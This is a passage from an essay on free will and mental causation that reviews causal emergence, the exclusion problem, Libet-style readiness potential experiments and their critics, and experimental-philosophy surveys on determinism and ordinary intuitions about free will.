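Hoel concedes that causal emergence disappears if every microstate leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Newton's laws work this way for a complete, isolated system, and so does the Schrödinger equation without collapse. He replies that only a model of the entire universe could be free of uncertainty, and that such a model would contain no causes because nobody outside it could intervene. In a real neuron, noise makes the exact exchange of ions unpredictable, but an incoming signal may still reliably make the cell fire. This is a good defence of how scientists talk about causes, but if the noise is only our ignorance of the rest of the universe, the higher level's extra causal power depends on that ignorance.

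Brennan Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's measures to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). The review also points out that in Hoel's theory someone has to choose beforehand how to group the states. For Ruth, that would mean already knowing which brain states count as intending to have tea.

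### One problem or two

In *Free Will and Mental Quausation* (2016), Sara Bernstein and Jessica Wilson argue that the problems of free will and mental causation are special cases of a single problem, which they call the problem of "quausation", from the Latin *qua*, meaning "as". It concerns whether a mental event can have effects *as* the kind of event it is, given reasons to think its kind is causally irrelevant. Ruth's intention seems not to matter to her request if her neurons are sufficient for it, just as the freedom of her choice seems not to matter if the remote past and the laws of nature are sufficient.

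Bernstein and Wilson also match positions on free will with positions on mental causation. Hard determinists, who think that determinism is true and leaves no free will, resemble physicalists who conclude that there are no mental states. Soft determinists, who accept both determinism and free will, resemble physicalists who think that mental states are real and depend on the brain but are distinct from it. So a sceptic about free will who thinks that Ruth's intention can be a cause even though her neurons already are should be able to explain why her choice can't be free if the past determines it.

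Kim's principle applies to causes that occur at the same time, and an earlier cause doesn't normally compete with a later one in the same chain. The first domino in a row doesn't stop the ninth from knocking over the tenth. Strawson can therefore accept that the shopper's generosity causes the gift to Oxfam. He asks where the generosity came from, which neither difference-making nor shared powers explains.

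Luke's case also shows that the two problems are separate, because his fear meets both of List and Menzies's conditions for causing him to stay at home, but he isn't free to go out.

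## Evidence on whether the experience of choosing misleads us

Even if an intention can be a cause, Ruth's conscious intention might appear only after her brain has begun to produce the word "tea". Sceptics who cite neuroscience often have this possibility in mind. An experience misleads someone only if it presents the world as it isn't, and choosing might do this in more than one way. It might seem to Ruth that her conscious decision started the process when something else did. It might also seem to her that nothing had already determined what she would ask for. Experimenters have mostly studied the timing of conscious decisions, while philosophers have argued about whether choosing feels undetermined.

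### Libet's clock

In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked six people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Each watched a spot go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. The researchers lined up forty recordings at the moment of movement and averaged them.

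According to *Volition and the Brain*, the readiness potential began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range of 225 to 1,200. Participants reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Honma and Inarimori (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, put the onset at 500 to 550 milliseconds for the type of readiness potential that precedes unplanned movements. Because this brain activity came before the reported urge, Libet concluded that the brain starts such actions unconsciously, although he thought people could still veto them in the time that remained.

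The clock may be the weakest part of the experiment. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* argues that it makes people turn a gradual experience into a single moment. At best their reports are imprecise, and at worst people have no access to their intentions and construct the reports from what they feel during and after the movement. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) found no effect from moderately altering the bodily sensations that go with moving, which counts a little against the worst case.

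In 2021 Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese published a meta-analysis of experiments like Libet's. They found much the same overall order of events as Libet had reported. But only a handful of studies had measured the crucial interval between the start of the brain activity and the conscious intention, so the estimate of its length was very uncertain.

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer interval in 2008. Fourteen people in a brain scanner pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they felt the urge, and a changing series of letters replaced the clock. Brain activity about seven seconds before a person reported deciding allowed a computer program to predict which button they would press. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, so the researchers estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds.

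However, the program was right only about 60% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time. This suggests a slight leaning towards one button more than it suggests a finished decision. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could do about as well using only a person's previous choices. Jeay Bizot (2023) tried to predict spontaneous choices of what to do from electrical recordings, but could not beat chance until very close to the movement. This doesn't support the idea that the brain settles such choices many seconds ahead, though it doesn't contradict Soon's result either, since the two methods measure different things.

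### Waiting for a random fluctuation

Libet assumed that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing a particular movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of it may be noise. In their model, *x* stands for activity in the parts of the brain that control movement, and a movement follows when *x* reaches a threshold. Over each short interval Δ*t*, the activity changes by

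Δ*x* = (I − k*x*)Δ*t* + noise

I is a steady upward push on the activity, present because participants know they are supposed to move sooner or later. The leak, k, pulls the activity back down. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, for example, the activity levels off at around 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the person then moves only when a random fluctuation carries the activity over it.

The slow build-up then comes partly from how researchers average the recordings. Someone who averaged a river's level over the days before every flood would find a gradual rise, even if the rain fell at random, because they would have left out the times when the river rose a little and went down again. Libet's method similarly included only periods that ended in a movement.

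Schurger and colleagues tested the model on sixteen people who repeated Libet's task. They fitted the model's parameters to how long participants waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model also very closely reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential in the fourteen people who had a measurable one. The researchers then played clicks at unpredictable times and had participants press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that began well before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for it.

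On this account, the decision to "move now" happens when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press on average. If the model is right, the decision and the awareness of it come at about the same time, so there may be no delay for Libet to explain. Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity.

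Some later work suggests that the brain activity before a voluntary movement is more than noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) gave people the dull task of waiting for a target to appear, but let them skip ahead when they liked. Brain recordings became more alike before these skips than before skips that the experimenters had ordered, which points to a consistent preparation process. The accumulator model can reproduce this result, but only if the noise also shrinks before a voluntary movement.

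Another way to avoid Libet's clock is to interrupt people and ask what they are intending at that moment. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) conclude that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This is compatible with both Libet's view that the preparation is unconscious and the view that there is no preparation yet. *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that even if the readiness potential is only a by-product of noise, it still comes before the action and the awareness of deciding.

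Libertarians gain little from the model, because a movement triggered by noise is no more up to someone than one triggered by unconscious preparation. But what triggers such movements may not matter much. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. Sooner or later they take a sip, and noise may explain why they reached for the cup then and not half a second later. They may still have put the cup there because they wanted the coffee. Libet's participants had likewise agreed to move before the recording began. *The performance of mind* argues that they had already made a conscious decision to move, and that only their awareness of exactly when they would carry it out came late.

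### A thousand dollars for charity

*Action fluency and conscious intention* lists four features that may help to make an action voluntary: being conscious of it, doing it spontaneously, doing it without an immediate external trigger, and doing it for a goal or in response to reasons. Most experiments have studied only one of these. Libet's participants acted spontaneously but had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas Ruth's choice involved plenty of reasons and almost no spontaneity.

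Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices that affected the outcome with choices that didn't, in eighteen people. Each trial showed the names of two charities. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key the participant pressed. When the choice mattered, people took 2.3 seconds on average and followed the preferences they had given beforehand 91% of the time. When it didn't, they took one second on average and followed those preferences 52% of the time, which is roughly chance.

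The researchers found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but none they could distinguish from zero before meaningful ones. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed the typical slope before arbitrary choices and only five did before meaningful ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's quicker meaningful choices with their slower arbitrary ones, so longer thinking time probably doesn't explain it.

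The evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent for choices that mattered is weaker. The main analysis did not clearly favour either an effect or no effect, though setting the baseline differently gave moderate support for no effect. A later signal, which reflects preparation of the left or right hand after someone has chosen, was the same for both kinds of choice.

If the result holds up, Libet's findings can't simply be applied to decisions that people make for reasons. It doesn't mean that such decisions begin in consciousness. Maoz and colleagues model them as a separate process, elsewhere in the brain, that adds up the value of each option until one reaches a threshold. That process would also have begun before the person had decided.

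### What the delay could mean

In *Effective Intentions* (2009), the philosopher Alfred Mele argues that Libet never showed that the early brain activity was a decision. It could have been an urge, or the start of something that might lead to an intention. Mele supports this with a 1999 experiment by Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno, in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound, and their muscles became active about 231 milliseconds after the sound. If an intention to move now takes about that long to produce a movement, Libet's participants formed their intentions at around the time they reported, not a third of a second earlier.

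Wilson accepts that the brain activity might be the choice. On her interpretation, the intention and the activity begin together, but the person needs a little time to register the intention as a complete thought. This would let her keep a kind of free will that no law governs. But it also weakens her argument from experience, because if people become aware of a choice only after it has begun, their experience is less direct evidence of how it began. Wilson could reply that a late report can still be accurate, as when someone hears thunder a few seconds after the lightning.

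List, in his interview with John Horgan, doubts that readiness potentials cause the movements that follow them. If people can still abort a movement after the readiness potential has started, it doesn't systematically make the difference to whether they move. But brain activity presumably precedes a decision to abort too, and experimenters could look for it.

Changing people's conscious intentions is a better way to find out whether those intentions make a difference. Mele cites research on plans that specify when and where someone will act. In a 1997 study by Sheina Orbell and colleagues, some women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the coming month also wrote down when and where they would do it. All the women who wrote down a plan did the examination, compared with 53% of those who intended to but didn't write one. Kim could say that the brain states underlying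 the plans caused the women to act. But that objection doesn't depend on timing, and the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that conscious planning has no effect.

The timing of brain activity also can't decide between Carroll and the sceptics. If Ruth's decision is weakly emergent, it consists of brain activity that earlier brain activity caused, so Carroll should expect, as the sceptics do, to find signs of it before she is aware of deciding. If the recordings had shown nothing before the conscious intention, Strawson would still have asked where the intention came from, and Carroll would have assumed that the electrodes had missed something. The experiments could threaten the narrower claim that people consciously start each movement at the moment they make it, but Ruth could have asked for tea because it was late even if that claim is false.

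### Does choosing feel uncaused?

Timothy O'Connor thinks people experience themselves as the source of their actions in a strong sense. In a passage that Honma and Inarimori quote, he describes deciding whether to go for a walk on an autumn evening. His moods and desires limit his options and may make some likelier, but the decision seems to him to be "no mere vector sum" of the forces acting on him. It seems to him that he brings it about himself and that nothing earlier settled it. John Searle similarly thinks that in normal action we feel we could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. If they are right about this experience and determinism is true, people are under an illusion almost whenever they act.

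In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, the philosopher Terry Horgan (not the John Horgan who interviewed List) agrees with much of the description but not with the conclusion. When you clench your fist, he says, it feels as if you close your fingers yourself and could have refrained, not as if you wish for them to close and then watch the wish close them. This is true even of someone handing their wallet to an armed robber, although it would be crazy to refuse.

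Horgan thinks it is almost impossible to experience a movement both as your own action and as caused by your mental states. When sudden pain makes people wince, the wince feels inevitable and doesn't feel like an action. This seems to support Nida-Rümelin, who inferred from her story of Alexa that ordinary experience excludes wishes and beliefs as causes. But two experiences can exclude each other even if the facts don't. Ruth can't experience her request both as something she could hold back and as inevitable, but it doesn't follow that the request can't be both an action and the effect of her wish to sleep.

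Horgan also asks what introspection can settle. Ruth's experience of asking for tea doesn't represent her neurons as causing the request. People easily confuse this with representing her neurons as *not* causing it. When Horgan examines his own experience, he can't tell whether it fits with determinism, or with every physical event having a physical cause.

He therefore looks for the answer elsewhere, beginning with why animals might have such experiences. A hungry bear benefits from registering that it can reach the berries on a nearby bush and that it can't stop a boulder rolling towards it. The difference between what the bear can influence and what it can't is real even if determinism is true. Horgan argues that a further requirement that the bear's movements be uncaused would have had no evolutionary benefit, so the experience probably contains no such requirement.

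This argument shows that the stronger content would bring no benefit, but not that it would do harm. A bear that experienced its options as completely undetermined would reach the berries just as well. If the simplest way for a brain to represent "I can" included something false, natural selection might never have removed it.

Horgan still has to explain why so many people think that determinism would rule out freedom. He suggests that the standard for calling something free depends on context. The man with the wallet is free by one everyday standard, since he could have refused, but not by another. Asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism raises the standard to its highest level, and Horgan accepts that a determined action isn't free by that standard. Coyne could then be right that nobody is free in his sense. He would be wrong only if he added that ordinary experience misleads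 people into thinking they are.

The philosopher Oisín Deery combines the two views by adapting David Chalmers's account of colour. On that account, a ripe tomato looks as if it has a perfect, simple redness that perhaps nothing really has. The experience is still accurate in an everyday sense, because the tomato has whatever property normally makes things look red. Deery thinks the experience of choosing likewise presents an ideal freedom that determinism would rule out, but is accurate in the everyday sense if the person is doing what people normally do when they choose. Whether this makes free will an illusion then depends on which kind of accuracy one cares about.

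### What people report about deliberating

In 2004 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 students who had not studied the philosophy of free will to imagine having made a difficult decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise". About two-thirds said they would mean they could have chosen otherwise if something had been different, such as what came to mind or what they wanted. About a third said they would mean they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same.

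Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols got the opposite result in 2013. They asked people to choose between two charities, either in imagination or with real money at stake. Those who agreed that it felt as if they could choose either one then read an explanation of determinism and had to pass a short test on it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that if determinism is true, they couldn't really have chosen differently, despite how it felt. Agreement averaged 5.60 for imagined choices and 5.78 for real ones.

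A further experiment tested whether the feeling of having options is only a feeling of not knowing something. Participants chose between two buttons, one of which paid five cents. They again tended to think that determinism would mean they couldn't have chosen differently (5.34), but not that it would mean they had known which button paid (2.66). Honma and Inarimori object that this was the wrong kind of ignorance to ask about. Philosophers such as Pereboom say that people who deliberate don't know which option they will choose, not that they don't know which one will pay.

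The participants may also have misunderstood determinism. In 2023 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave people a description of a deterministic world, then questioned those who passed a basic comprehension test. About 95% agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effects in such a world. About the same proportion of another group agreed with a statement implying fatalism, and about two-thirds of a third group assumed that some things in the deterministic world weren't determined. Many people who say that determinism rules out choice may therefore have something other than determinism in mind.

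Honma and Inarimori also raise four more general problems for this research:

- People's experiences may simply differ, and one person's may vary from one choice to the next. If so, nobody can defend a theory of free will by saying how choosing feels to everyone.
- Philosophers' theories may shape their experiences. If O'Connor experiences himself as an uncaused source because he already believes that he is one, his experience adds nothing to the case for his belief.
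- People may not be able to describe their experience in enough detail. Most of us can tell coffee from apple juice but would struggle to describe the flavour of a particular coffee, and the experience of choosing may not contain anything as specific as determinism or its absence.
- Careful deliberation may be the wrong thing to study. Van Inwagen thinks that people exercise free will only in rare conflicts, such as those between duty and desire. If he is wrong, research on difficult decisions leaves out most of the occasions on which people act freely.

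It is hard to keep people's theories from shaping their experience. Honma and Inarimori recommend studying people who aren't philosophers, because they have fewer theories that could influence it. But most non-philosophers need an explanation of determinism before they can answer the question, and the explanation may change how they remember their experience.

### What people mean by free will

Researchers can ask people whether someone in a story acted freely, instead of asking about experience. In 2005 Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer that predicts events from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it correctly predicts that he will rob a bank on a certain day. 76% of participants said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% said that he was to blame. Most people also said he acted freely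 in other versions, where he saved a child or went jogging.

Nichols and Joshua Knobe found in 2007 that people's answers about moral responsibility depend on how one asks the question. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. When they described a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, 72% said he was fully responsible.

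Emotion seems to explain part of the difference. In another of their experiments, 64% of participants held a rapist in the deterministic universe fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a man who cheated on his taxes. Emotion can't easily explain why people think Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, though. Later studies of free will and determinism have also had mixed results, so ordinary people may not share a single view.

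Describing the mind in physical terms can also affect people's judgments about free will. In 2007 Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran asked people about a planet where earlier events completely determine the inhabitants' decisions. Some participants read that these events were the inhabitants' thoughts, desires and plans, and others read that they were chemical reactions and processes in the brain. Those who read the neural version were less willing to attribute free will and responsibility to the inhabitants. They may have assumed that if neurons produce a decision, thoughts do not, which is close to the conclusion of Kim's exclusion argument.

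But people don't always see brain science as a threat to free will. In 2014 Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter told participants about a future brain scanner that could predict all of a woman's decisions. Most participants still thought she had free will, unless scientists could also use the technology to change her decisions. They evidently didn't share Carroll's worry that he might lose his free will if someone could reliably predict his behavior.

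Professional philosophers disagree too, but most believe in free will. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 78% were compatibilists or libertarians, and compatibilism and physicalism each had majority support.

Such figures can help clarify what "free will" means. If most people called Jeremy free while understanding that the past had determined the robbery, sceptics could not easily accuse compatibilists of redefining the term. The survey is also weak evidence that philosophers haven't found a decisive argument against compatibilism, since many of those who favour it know the consequence argument well. But a majority of the public or of philosophers cannot settle whether Ruth's neurons obey the known laws of physics. A word can also have a clear ordinary meaning even if nothing fits it, as "witch" did when people wrongly believed that witches existed.
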